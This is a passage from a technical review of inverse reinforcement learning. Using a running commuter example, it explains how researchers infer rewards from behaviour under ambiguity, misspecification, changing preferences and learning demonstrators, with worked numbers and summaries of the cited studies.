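2. For each environment, compute how strongly the expert's policy there would respond to small changes in the weights. Request the next demonstration where that response is strongest in directions that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain, then update the estimate and repeat.

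After the first phase, the loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. Using the learned reward in an environment outside this set adds a second loss that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but that none of the available environments reveal.

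Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three rewarded goals. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the first phase did as well as visiting the mazes in rotation did with 100. It often chose mazes that no one could solve, which can still be informative. When every goal in an open maze is walled off, the expert wanders at random, which reveals that all the ordinary squares have the same reward. These were small problems with exact solutions, and the method requires an engineer who can easily rearrange the environment. This is realistic for a robotics laboratory that can change an object's weight or friction, but less realistic for a city.

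### Keeping every reward that fits

When no new environment is available, an analyst can compute the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the data, instead of looking for a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as a constraint that every reward in the set must satisfy. A demonstration by an optimal expert rules out any reward under which another policy would do better. A comparison rules out any reward that gives the rejected outcome a higher total than the preferred one.

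They point out that most existing algorithms in effect pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. They propose instead choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set. Suppose we are sure that the commuter's b lies between 0.028 and 0.403. The toll-road share at $10 is then between 26% and 77%. The robust prediction is the midpoint, about 52%, which can be wrong by at most 25 percentage points. An arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by as much as 51 percentage points.

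The size of the worst-case loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who values three kinds of object along a road, and asked how much better "always steer right" was for Alice than "always steer left". The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback (one demonstration and five comparisons) were consistent with values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust estimate was 0.20, with an error of up to 0.82. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

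If the desired output is itself a reward, the most robust choice may lie outside the feasible set, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring. Such a reward would not explain the data, but it may still be the safest one to use.

Feasible sets can also do without the softmax rule. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only for a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. Suppose the commuter loses at most 0.3 a morning on average. If the toll road is better, the commuter gives up the gap on the 20% of mornings spent on the free road, so the gap can be at most 1.5. If the free road is better, the loss falls on the other 80%, so the gap can be at most 0.375. The feasible set is therefore

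−0.375 ≤ 15a − 4b ≤ 1.5

This is much vaguer than 15a − 4b = 1.386, but it holds whatever causes the commuter's errors.

Each further demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink. Kim and colleagues show that it can shrink towards the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that their behaviour covers enough of the alternatives. However, a reward that is the same for every action always stays in the set, as the all-zero reward did for Ng and Russell, so the analyst needs another rule to exclude it. Somebody also has to declare the limits, and if a demonstrator is worse than declared, the constraint may exclude the true reward.

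### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these remedies assume that the analyst has the right rule connecting rewards to behaviour, or at least the right limit on errors. If the rule is wrong, the data may single out the wrong reward with great precision.

Suppose that the commuter's true weights are a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, so that a minute is worth 40 cents. On 40% of mornings the commuter is half asleep and takes the toll road out of habit, and on the other mornings follows the softmax rule. The toll-road share is then 84% at $4 and 56% at $8. An analyst who applies the softmax rule to every morning gets a = 0.203 and b = 0.350, and concludes that a minute is worth 58 cents. Data from a million mornings would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. At $8 the free road is better for this commuter, but the toll road scores higher under the analyst's estimated reward.

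*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, analyses which errors of this kind the common models tolerate. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds if the learned reward only has to lead to the right optimal policy, and maximum causal entropy lies between the two. The commuter illustrates why the Boltzmann-rational model does well. If the commuter takes the better road more often than the worse one, a softmax fit will rank the roads correctly, whatever the exact pattern of errors. The model fails at $8 because habit makes the commuter take the worse road more often.

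Assuming the wrong noise scale σ is one of the safer mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong σ still ranks all policies correctly. In the commuter's case, doubling the assumed σ doubles the estimates of a and b but leaves the value of a minute unchanged. A wrong discount factor can do more harm. An analyst who assumed γ = 0.5 in the bakery problem would value the bakery street at 3.6 instead of 2, and might send the commuter on a detour that isn't worth it.

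Real people will not match any of these models exactly, so a yes-or-no answer about robustness is of limited use. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions on how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen threshold.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, altered the Bellman equation to simulate people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses or too confident of being in control, and then inferred these people's rewards from their behaviour. Treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

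Chan and colleagues found that, with the right model of a person's bias, they could infer the reward function better than they could for a perfectly rational person. Every type of bias they tried except loss aversion improved the inference at some strength. In one example, a driver may prefer a high speed or a low one. A rational driver behaves the same way with either preference, so the behaviour reveals nothing about it. A short-sighted driver either merges and stays in lane or starts to pass on the right to make more progress, depending on the preference. The researchers also found evidence that an analyst who assumes the right type of bias but has only a rough idea of its strength still does better than one who assumes noise. Since the biased people were simulated, the experiment can't show which biases matter most in real data.

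Data from new environments can show that a model is wrong, even though it can't correct the model. For the half-asleep commuter, the analyst's weights predict a toll-road share of 39% at a $10 toll, but the real share would be 47%. This gap would reach two standard errors only after about 500 mornings at each of the three tolls, or around six years of commuting, and the commuter's preferences may well change in that time.

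## Estimating a reward that changes over time

Suppose the toll stays at $4 and neither road changes. The commuter takes the toll road on 80 of the first 100 mornings and on only 20 of the next 100. A softmax fit to all 200 mornings gives a toll-road share of 50%, as if the commuter were indifferent between the roads, which was true in neither period. The gap 15a − 4b was 1.386 in the first period and −1.386 in the second. If a was 0.2 throughout, b rose from 0.40 to 1.10, and the value of a minute fell from 50 cents to 18 cents.

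Researchers usually score such models by log-likelihood, here the average log probability assigned to the observed choices, preferably using data held back from fitting. The fixed reward scores −0.69 per morning, and a model with the right reward for each period scores −0.50. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50% and 61% for the commuter's actual choice.

Methods that assume perfect optimality fail more visibly. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) that Ng and Russell's margin method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere when an agent alternates between conflicting goals. They propose splitting the record wherever the goal changed and fitting a reward to each piece. They demonstrated this on a simulated snake that chases a reward around a grid, and they told the algorithm when the reward had moved.

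In most datasets, the time when the goal changed is unknown, and the methods below deal with this in different ways. They assume that the reward has changed; determining whether it has is a separate problem.

### Letting old data fade

An analyst who only wants the current reward can give older mornings less weight. If each morning counts 0.98 times as much as the one after it, the estimated share on day 200 is 27%, much closer to the current 20%. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, from 200 mornings to about 96. The table assumes that the commuter's toll-road mornings are spread evenly through each period.

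| Weight kept per day | Estimated toll-road share | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 0.99 | 36% | 152 | 3.2 points |
| 0.98 | 27% | 96 | 4.1 points |
| 0.95 | 20% | 39 | 6.4 points |
| 0.90 | 20% | 19 | 9.2 points |

The best factor depends on how often the reward changes, which the analyst has to guess beforehand. In this example, 0.95 looks ideal because the switch happened 100 mornings ago. Ten mornings after the switch, even a factor of 0.90 would have put the share at 41%.

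*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies this weighting to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by ρ^(T−1−t), where T is the number of time steps and ρ is the factor in the table's first column. Every comparison therefore needs a date. The reduction in effective sample size matters less with a large dataset, since 100,000 comparisons spread evenly over the 200 days would still be equivalent to about 48,000. But the weighting depends only on a comparison's age, so evidence about the commuter's dislike of lost time loses weight as fast as evidence about money, even if that dislike never changed.

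A running estimate can forget in a similar way without storing the record. Maximum entropy IRL moves its weights by α times observed minus predicted. If we do this once a morning for the gap g = 15a − 4b, the update is

g ← g + α(x − p)

where x is 1 if the commuter took the toll road and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the current g gives to the toll road. Fitting algorithms often shrink α as they go, so that the estimate settles. With a constant α the estimate never settles, which is why it can follow a change.

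With α = 0.1, the predicted share takes about 31 mornings after the switch to fall from 80% to 50%, and reaches about 26% after 100 mornings. Even when nothing is changing, it fluctuates by about 4 percentage points either way. Raising α to 0.3 shortens the fall to 50% to about 10 mornings but increases the fluctuation to 6 points. If the gap drifts steadily, the estimate never catches up. For example, when the gap moves by 0.01 a morning and the roads are about equally popular, an estimate with α = 0.1 stays about 40 mornings behind.

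*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2020) considers an observer who watches other systems learn. Each system tries to increase its own reward in small noisy steps, and the observer sees where each step started and a noisy measurement of the reward's slope there. The observer runs an algorithm that uses these slopes to take its own steps. Because the observer can't choose where the slopes are measured, the algorithm gives more weight to those measured close to its current position. It also adds random noise to every step. In the long run it visits each point θ with a frequency proportional to exp(R(θ)), where R is the reward, so the logarithm of the frequencies gives the reward up to an additive constant.

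*Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) adds guarantees for a finite number of steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends the approach to a reward that changes over time and is aimed at sensors such as adaptive radars. However, few observers of people or animals could measure the slope of a reward.

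### A few goals with drifting weights

Forgetting old data works poorly for an agent whose goals change within minutes, because too little recent data remains. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) addresses this problem for mice in a maze, whose thirst, fatigue and curiosity can change during one trip. Estimating a separate reward for every state at every time step would involve far too many unknowns, since even a 5 × 5 grid followed for 50 steps has 1,250.

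Dynamic IRL instead builds the reward from K goal maps:

Rₜ(s) = w₁,ₜ m₁(s) + … + w_K,ₜ m_K(s)

Each map m gives every place a fixed reward. One map might be high only at the water and another only at home. The weights w set how much each map counts at time t. With |S| states and T time steps, using K maps reduces the number of unknowns from |S| × T to (|S| + T) × K. For two maps on the grid, this is a reduction from 1,250 to 150.

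The method also assumes that each weight follows a random walk, equal to its previous value plus a random change with variance σ². The fit therefore includes a penalty of (change in weight)²/(2σ²) at every step. If the same penalty were applied to the commuter's gap with σ = 0.1, a jump of 2.77 in a single morning would lower the log probability by 384, while the same change spread evenly over 50 mornings would lower it by 7.7. The fitted change would therefore be gradual, and because the fit uses the whole record, it would begin before the real change did.

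The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the weights fixed, and adjust the maps by gradient ascent to make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty on large rewards.
2. Hold the maps fixed, and adjust the weights in the same way, with the random-walk penalty.

Each update requires the policy at every time step, so the algorithm solves a separate soft Bellman equation for each step, using known transition probabilities. The equation for time t applies Rₜ to all future steps as well. In the model, the mouse therefore plans as if its current thirst would last forever. The analyst must also choose K, σ, γ and the strength of the penalty on the maps. Ashwood and colleagues tried many values and kept those that best predicted held-out trips.

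Ashwood and colleagues used recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues of two groups of ten mice, which roamed a labyrinth with 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. At each node a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one branch. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips from this group, fitted the model to 160 of them and tested it on the other 40.

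For the thirsty mice, two reward maps were enough, one with its reward at the water port and the other with its reward at the entrance, the mice's home. The port was more rewarding when the mice came in, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the mice with plenty of water, one map had its reward at home and the other, an "explore" map, had rewards at many places in the maze. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted the held-out trips far better than maximum entropy IRL with a fixed reward.

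The method can thus detect changes over a few seconds, but only by pooling many trips. It needs over a hundred, because a single decision may give no information about the current goal, and it assumes that the weights follow the same schedule in every trip. This makes the smooth curves hard to interpret, because the pooled weights would change gradually even if each mouse turned for home abruptly, as long as the mice did so at different times.

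A shared schedule is more plausible for a short, practised movement. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people reaching for a bar from five starting postures. They split each movement into windows about two samples long and gave each window its own weights on seven costs, such as joint acceleration and torque. They learned one schedule of weights for everyone from 75 of the 1,500 movements. Joint acceleration mattered most, especially near the start and end of the reach.

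Mehrdad and colleagues report that this schedule reduced the error in predicted joint angles by about 27%, compared with fixed weights for each person. The errors they list for the five postures give a reduction nearer 20%. The fixed weights also came from an earlier study that used a different fitting algorithm, so some of the reduction may be due to the algorithm rather than the changing weights.

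Dynamic IRL learns a separate reward for each state in each map, which limits it to small environments. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also covers the natural movement of free-roaming mice, but it shows inferred rewards only for its discrete experiments, because the values needed to compute the rewards are intractable in its other experiments.

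### Jumping from one goal to another

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume that animals switch between goals instead of blending them. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the observed agent has K reward functions, called intentions, and acts on one at a time. A table gives the probability of switching from each intention to any other at the next step.

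The algorithm estimates the rewards, the table and the intention behind every action by expectation-maximisation. It first uses its current rewards and table, along with the whole trip, to compute the probability of each intention at each step. It then re-estimates the table from these probabilities and refits each intention's reward, giving most weight to the steps where that intention was probably active. It repeats both stages until the estimates stop improving.

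Suppose the commuter's intention is either "hurried", with a toll-road share of 80%, or "frugal", with a share of 20%, and has a 1% chance of switching each morning. Each free-road morning multiplies the odds of "frugal" by four. After a long run of toll-road mornings, three free-road mornings in a row raise the probability of "frugal" to just over 50%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. With the fading weights or the constant step, the predicted toll-road share took about a month to fall to 50%.

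This model is quick because it already has both rewards. If the commuter developed a third way of choosing, the model would assign those mornings to whichever of the two intentions fitted them better, until someone refitted it with K = 3.

Zhu and colleagues also found very short-lived intentions in real data. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was usually choosing correctly, the researchers moved the water to the other side. The fitted model had three intentions. In the first, which accounted for most of the good performance, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. In the second, they responded to failure at random and chose correctly 64% of the time. In the third, they switched sides regardless of the outcome, usually for only a few trials after the water moved.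 The researchers used a version of the method for these data that does not need known transition probabilities.

### How much the past matters

The switching probabilities in the table don't depend on what happened earlier. If the commuter has a 1% chance of turning frugal, that chance is the same after two hurried mornings as after two hundred. This doesn't fit thirst or fatigue, because a mouse that has drunk a lot is more likely to stop looking for water.

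SWIRL, which Ke and colleagues introduced in 2025, partly fixes this. It lets the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is. It also lets the reward depend on where the animal has recently been, by treating each recent history as a separate state. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) note in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that a history of two positions turns the labyrinth's 127 states into 16,129. Three positions would make over two million, so in practice the analyst has to choose a short history length in advance.

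Their own model, PRISM, replaces the table with a small recurrent neural network, which reads the trip step by step and carries forward a running summary. At each step t it outputs a weight fₖ(t) for each intention k. The model combines this with how well the intention explains the action:

P(intention k at step t) ∝ fₖ(t) × πₖ(uₜ | sₜ)

Here πₖ is the softmax policy for that intention's reward. The rest of the method is expectation-maximisation, as before, and the network learns how much of the history to use. PRISM still needs known or estimated transition probabilities and a chosen number of intentions.

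Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that heads for one corner of a grid but may give up and return to the start. A hidden counter goes up by one each time the agent hits a barrier. The agent's chance of changing goals is 15% times the count, capped at 90%, and the counter resets to zero after a change. A table with a fixed chance of giving up cannot represent this. PRISM predicted held-out moves best, and its probability of "abandon" rose with the hidden count.

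PRISM improved the recovered rewards only modestly. The error was measured as the difference between the value of the policy learned for each goal and the true value. For giving up, the error was 5.60 with PRISM and 6.12 with hierarchical inverse Q-learning. For reaching the corner, the errors were 2.40 and 2.51, and a single fixed reward did better than either, at 2.06.

The labyrinth data consisted of 238 stretches of 500 steps from the ten water-restricted mice. The last column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to a mouse's actual move. Random guessing would give 25%.

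| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, one reward | −0.87 | 42% |
| SWIRL | −0.73 | 48% |
| PRISM, three rewards | −0.65 | 52% |
| PRISM, six rewards | −0.52 | 59% |

With three rewards, PRISM found intentions that match water-seeking, going home and exploring. But its lead over SWIRL may be partly an artefact, because the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step, which is the action it is scored on predicting. A network given only earlier actions would allow a cleaner comparison.

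The scores keep rising as researchers add rewards, so they can't be used to determine how many goals a mouse has. Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards because drinking and going home are visible in the data and exploration accounts for much of the rest. Zhu and colleagues chose two, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The analyst's choices also influence how often the goal appears to change. PRISM's training included penalties on rapid switching in the labyrinth experiment but not in the others.

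Whether the mice's rewards drift or jump is also less certain than the switching papers suggest. Zhu and colleagues found that their method predicted both groups of mice better than dynamic IRL did, and concluded that a step function probably describes the animals' goals better than a smooth one. But their method also fits rewards with a different algorithm and lets the reward depend on the action, while dynamic IRL uses rewards for places only. In a simulated grid, their method outperformed dynamic IRL even when both had one fixed reward, so some of its advantage does not come from switching.

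PRISM's other test used BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings in which people steer robot arms by remote control. The researchers sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups, which they treated as states, and the arm's movements into 32 groups, which they treated as actions. With four rewards, the model divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling, though nobody had labelled these phases. The held-out score improved from −2.52 with one reward to −1.17 with four. It was still improving at six, but with five or more rewards the segments were too short to interpret.

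PRISM can track a change in the reward within a single grasp, but only afterward, because it needs the complete recording. In preliminary tests, a version suited to live use predicted actions about as well but produced rewards that were harder to interpret.

### The fewest switches that fit

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for a reward that changes as few times as possible among all those that would produce the observed policy. Some rule of this kind is needed because behaviour determines a time-varying reward even less than a fixed one. Their method doesn't require choosing the number of goals or modelling how one goal follows another.

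Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, marks a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the search on the remaining steps. Checking a stretch only requires testing whether a set of linear equations has a solution. They prove that no other solution has fewer switches, because the last constant stretch of any valid solution can't start earlier than the algorithm's, and the same then holds for each earlier stretch.

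The method allows the reward to change at any step and by any amount. It requires the transition probabilities and an accurate estimate of the policy in every state at every time step. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid where the reward switched five times in 50 steps, the method found all five switches when given the exact policy. The table shows the results when it had to estimate the policy from recorded trips.

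| Number of trips | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

Even 200,000 trips provide an average of 8,000 observations for each state at each time step. The algorithm allows a margin of error around every estimated probability, and with less data the margins are wide enough for a simpler reward to fit. A mouse could not make eight million trips, but the method could be useful for a software agent whose action probabilities an engineer can read directly.

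A companion method looks for few goal maps rather than few switches, and it does not assume a random walk. The researchers learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, computed new policies for two altered grids, and scored those policies on trips by an agent with the true reward. With extra walls, the score was −1.25 for the new method, −1.32 for a fixed reward and −1.35 for dynamic IRL. In a grid with sticky squares, the scores were −1.24, −1.33 and −1.28 respectively. The fixed reward had the advantage of using the true features, but a reward that varies over time still does not necessarily transfer better than a fixed one.

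These methods also differ in what they assume the agent expects. In Shehab and colleagues' model, the agent knows the whole schedule of its future rewards and plans for it. In dynamic IRL and the switching models, the agent plans as though its current goal will last. A commuter who knows their pay will be cut next month might start looking for a cheaper flat now. Dynamic IRL would explain the search as a current dislike of rent, while Shehab and colleagues' model could explain it as preparation for the pay cut.

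### Adapting from a handful of answers

A system that has already learned how preferences vary among many people may need only a few answers to estimate one person's current reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on comparisons by many people. A transformer can pick up a pattern from examples in its input, so it can use a few answers from somebody new to predict that person's next choice without retraining.

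A simplified transformer can provably fail to estimate rewards correctly, however many answers it receives. Suppose one option's reward is higher by g, and an answer is recorded as +1 when that option is chosen and −1 when the other is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average answer is tanh(g/2), which is 0.46 for a gap of 1, 0.76 for a gap of 2 and 0.96 for a gap of 4. The simplified network can only multiply such averages by fixed numbers. If it is right for a gap of 1, it estimates a gap of 2 as 1.65 and a gap of 4 as 2.09.

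Response times can repair this, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model in which evidence builds up at an average rate of g, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. In suitable units the average response time is tanh(g/2)/2g, and so

g = average answer / (2 × average response time)

A gap of 4 produces an average answer of 0.96 and an average time of 0.12, and the formula returns 4.

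Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but they prove this only for their simplified network. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, for example, converts the commuter's 80% into a gap of 1.386 without using response times. Still, a full transformer also has trouble adapting from choices alone. When the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated choices, its accuracy fell from 92.5% for familiar kinds of people to 69.4% for an unfamiliar kind. With response times, it fell only from 90.5% to 87.5%.

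They also used real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy for people it had not seen in training.

| Answers from the new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Sixteen answers are far fewer than the other methods need, but someone must first collect training data from many people, including their response times. A single response time is also very noisy, and the theory averages over several people who share the same reward.

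The experiments tested new people, not people whose preferences had changed. For someone whose preferences have changed, the answers should all come from after the change. The simplified network averages over its examples, so if eight of the sixteen are out of date, its estimate will be wrong in the same way as the static fit to the commuter's 200 mornings.

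## Telling a changed preference from learning or noise

In the models of drift and switching, the commuter's toll-road share fell from 80% to 20% after 100 mornings because the reward changed, with b rising from 0.40 to 1.10. The share could also have fallen this way with b at 1.10 from the start, if the commuter believed for the first 100 mornings that the free road took 49 minutes and then discovered that it takes 35. The commuter would have judged the gap between the roads to be 0.2 × 29 − 1.10 × 4 = 1.4 at first and 0.2 × 15 − 1.10 × 4 = −1.4 afterwards, which again gives shares of 80% and 20%.

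In that case, a minute would have been worth 18 cents to the commuter all along, and an app that learned from the first 100 mornings to recommend the toll road would have been repeating their mistake.

Carelessness alone can't explain this record, because choosing more randomly moves the share towards 50% but never past it. Carelessness could explain a smaller change, such as a fall from 80% to 60%. That fall might mean that b has risen from 0.40 to 0.65, or that the commuter has the same preferences but is choosing less carefully, so σ has risen from 1 to 3.4.

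### What a learner reveals that an expert doesn't

A model of a learner needs one rule that turns the learner's current estimates into choices and another that updates those estimates after each outcome. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used the softmax rule for choices and several versions of Q-learning for updates. For each candidate reward, their algorithm replays the record, works out what the learner would have believed at each point, and computes the probability of the next choice.

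In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. At ε = 0.5, the choice of action makes no difference, so an expert who knows this picks either one and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know it tends to repeat an action that produced the preferred fruit and abandon one that didn't, so their second choice reveals their preference.

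A learner's behaviour can even reveal shaping terms, which an expert's behaviour hides. In the bakery problem, an experienced commuter turns left on 86% of mornings under both the true reward and the log-probability reward. But the two rewards lead to different behaviour in a newcomer who starts out expecting 0 from either turn and happens to turn left on the first morning. Under the true reward, the trip is worth 1.8, so the newcomer turns left again with probability 86%. Under the log-probability reward, the trip is worth −0.15, slightly less than the 0 expected from turning right, so the probability is only 46%. Giles and Chan simulated a larger case with four rewards that differed only by shaping. The expert's behaviour gave no information about which reward was the true one, but the behaviour of the less noisy of two learners eventually identified it with near certainty.

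This extra information resolves the original ambiguity only if the analyst knows what the learner expected at the start. A newcomer with the log-probability reward who began by expecting −1.95 from each turn would behave exactly like one with the true reward who began by expecting 0.

Giles and Chan also compared learners with experts in a small grid with 25 possible rewards. The learner was more informative when the demonstrators' choices were noisy (σ = 0.5), and the expert was more informative when they were more consistent (σ = 0.1). But the analyst had to model the learning. When Giles and Chan treated a learner as having a fixed policy, the probability of the true reward was barely above its starting value of 4% after 181 runs. When they modelled the learning, even with a somewhat inaccurate update rule, the probability was usually at least 20%. The early runs were the most misleading,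 which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations.

### Reading the reward from policy updates

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner improves by small steps in whichever direction increases its expected return fastest. For the commuter, let g be the log odds of taking the toll road and p the corresponding probability. The expected reward is p × R(toll) + (1 − p) × R(free), and its slope with respect to g is p(1 − p)(15a − 4b). A step of size α is therefore

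g ← g + α p(1 − p)(15a − 4b)

If α = 1 and one step takes g from 0 to 0.35, then 15a − 4b is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. If 15a − 4b were twice as large, the same step would change g by twice as much, so the speed of learning indicates how much the choice matters to the commuter. Such a commuter would eventually take the toll road almost every day, and by then we could tell from the choices which road is better, but hardly by how much.

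With many features, Ramponi and colleagues find the weights that minimise the squared distance between the observed and predicted policy changes, as in linear regression. This works only if the features affect the updates in sufficiently different ways. At a constant $4 toll they don't, so we still can't separate a from b by watching the commuter learn. We also can't determine α and the size of the reward separately, because a slow learner with a large gap takes the same steps as a fast learner with a small one.

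An observer rarely sees a learner's policy directly, so the full method, LOGEL, first uses recorded behaviour to clone the policy at each stage of learning. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the reward weights. In a small grid, it recovered useful rewards from four kinds of learner, including a Q-learner, which doesn't follow the gradient directly. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that the policy improves at every step, failed on one of the four. LOGEL also found good rewards on two simulated robots, although on one of them, policies trained on the learned reward improved more slowly than the original learner.

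Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. To clone a policy that keeps changing, they group consecutive runs into bundles and treat each bundle as if one policy had produced it. Larger bundles reduce the sampling error but mix policies that differ more, much as slower forgetting did for the commuter's drifting reward. Their method also assumes that the observer knows the learner's step size and sees every state and action.

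Both methods require the reward to stay fixed while the learner improves. In Krishnamurthy's setting, where the observer can measure the reward's slope, the reward may also jump at random, and neither the learners nor the observer sees the jumps.

### When a learner gives up on an option

Observers usually don't know how a person updates their estimates, so methods that assume less about this would help. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an observer can infer from when a learner abandons an option. Suppose a newcomer alternates between the two roads and drops one when its average reward falls behind the other's by 5/√n points, where n is the number of times the newcomer has tried each road. The newcomer will drop a road that is 1 point worse after about 25 tries, and one that is half a point worse after about 100. An observer who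 knows the rule can estimate the gap from the number of tries.

The error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and no method could do much better. A learner who takes the worse road on only a few mornings therefore reveals little about how bad it is. If the observer knows the form of the rule but not the number 5, every estimated gap is off by the same factor, so the observer can still tell that one road is twice as far behind as another.

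Some sensible learners make choices that don't reveal how much better one option is than another. For example, a newcomer might try two roads equally often for a month and then stick with the better one. The trial lasts a month however large the difference is, so the choices show only which road the newcomer found better.

### The 2026 results on what can be inferred

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two assumptions about the learner. The first is only that its average regret vanishes, meaning the reward it loses per morning, compared with always taking the best road, eventually falls towards zero.

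An observer can then predict the best action by assuming that it is the road the learner took yesterday. These predictions repeat the learner's own choices one day late, so the observer's total loss is at most the learner's total loss plus the loss from the first guess, and the observer's average loss also falls towards zero. In a problem with several states, the observer copies the last action the learner took in each state, and the extra loss comes from one first guess per state.

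Even when regret is zero, the observer may be unable to tell the size of the rewards. Suppose the commuter takes the toll road every morning. Regret is zero if the toll road is worth 1 and the free road 0, but it is also zero if both are worth 0.5. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so any method's error will average at least half the distance between the two sets of rewards in at least one of them, however long the record. The same argument rules out a guarantee of accurate estimates for every learner with vanishing regret. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a particular learning rule.

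The second assumption is that the learner follows the softmax rule with a known σ, using estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can then apply Hotz and Miller's shortcut, using the observed frequencies of the learner's actions as the choice probabilities. Suppose the commuter is indifferent for 50 mornings, then learns that the toll road is better by 1.386 and takes it with probability 80% from then on. The observer's estimate of this difference is 0.62 after 100 mornings in total, 1.30 after 1,000 and 1.38 after 10,000.

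The proof splits the error into two parts. The recorded frequencies differ from the learner's average probabilities by chance, and this difference shrinks as the record grows. The average probabilities differ from the final ones because the learner's estimates were wrong on the early mornings, but those mornings become a smaller fraction of the total over time. Converting frequencies back to values magnifies both errors for actions that the learner rarely takes.

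The softmax commuter takes the worse road on 20% of mornings forever, so this commuter's average regret stays at 0.28 a morning. These continuing mistakes allow the observer to measure the gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the softmax rule models an inability to choose perfectly, not exploration.

As with an expert, the observer recovers only Q-values, up to a constant in each state, so it may still be unable to tell the true reward from a shaped version of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the reward for an action varies from one try to the next, which is a common reason to try an action more than once.

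### Doctors' beliefs and doctors' priorities

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applied a model of learning to records of US liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. When an organ became available, doctors chose among the patients on the waiting list. The model weighs eight features of each match, such as the patient's age and whether the blood types were compatible. It assumes one true set of weights, which doctors gradually learn about from the results of their decisions.

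One version of the model assumes that doctors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Because the record doesn't include how doctors judged each result, the algorithm has to infer these judgements along with the beliefs. For the real records, Hüyük and colleagues used a version that drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that the weights change smoothly, as a random walk.

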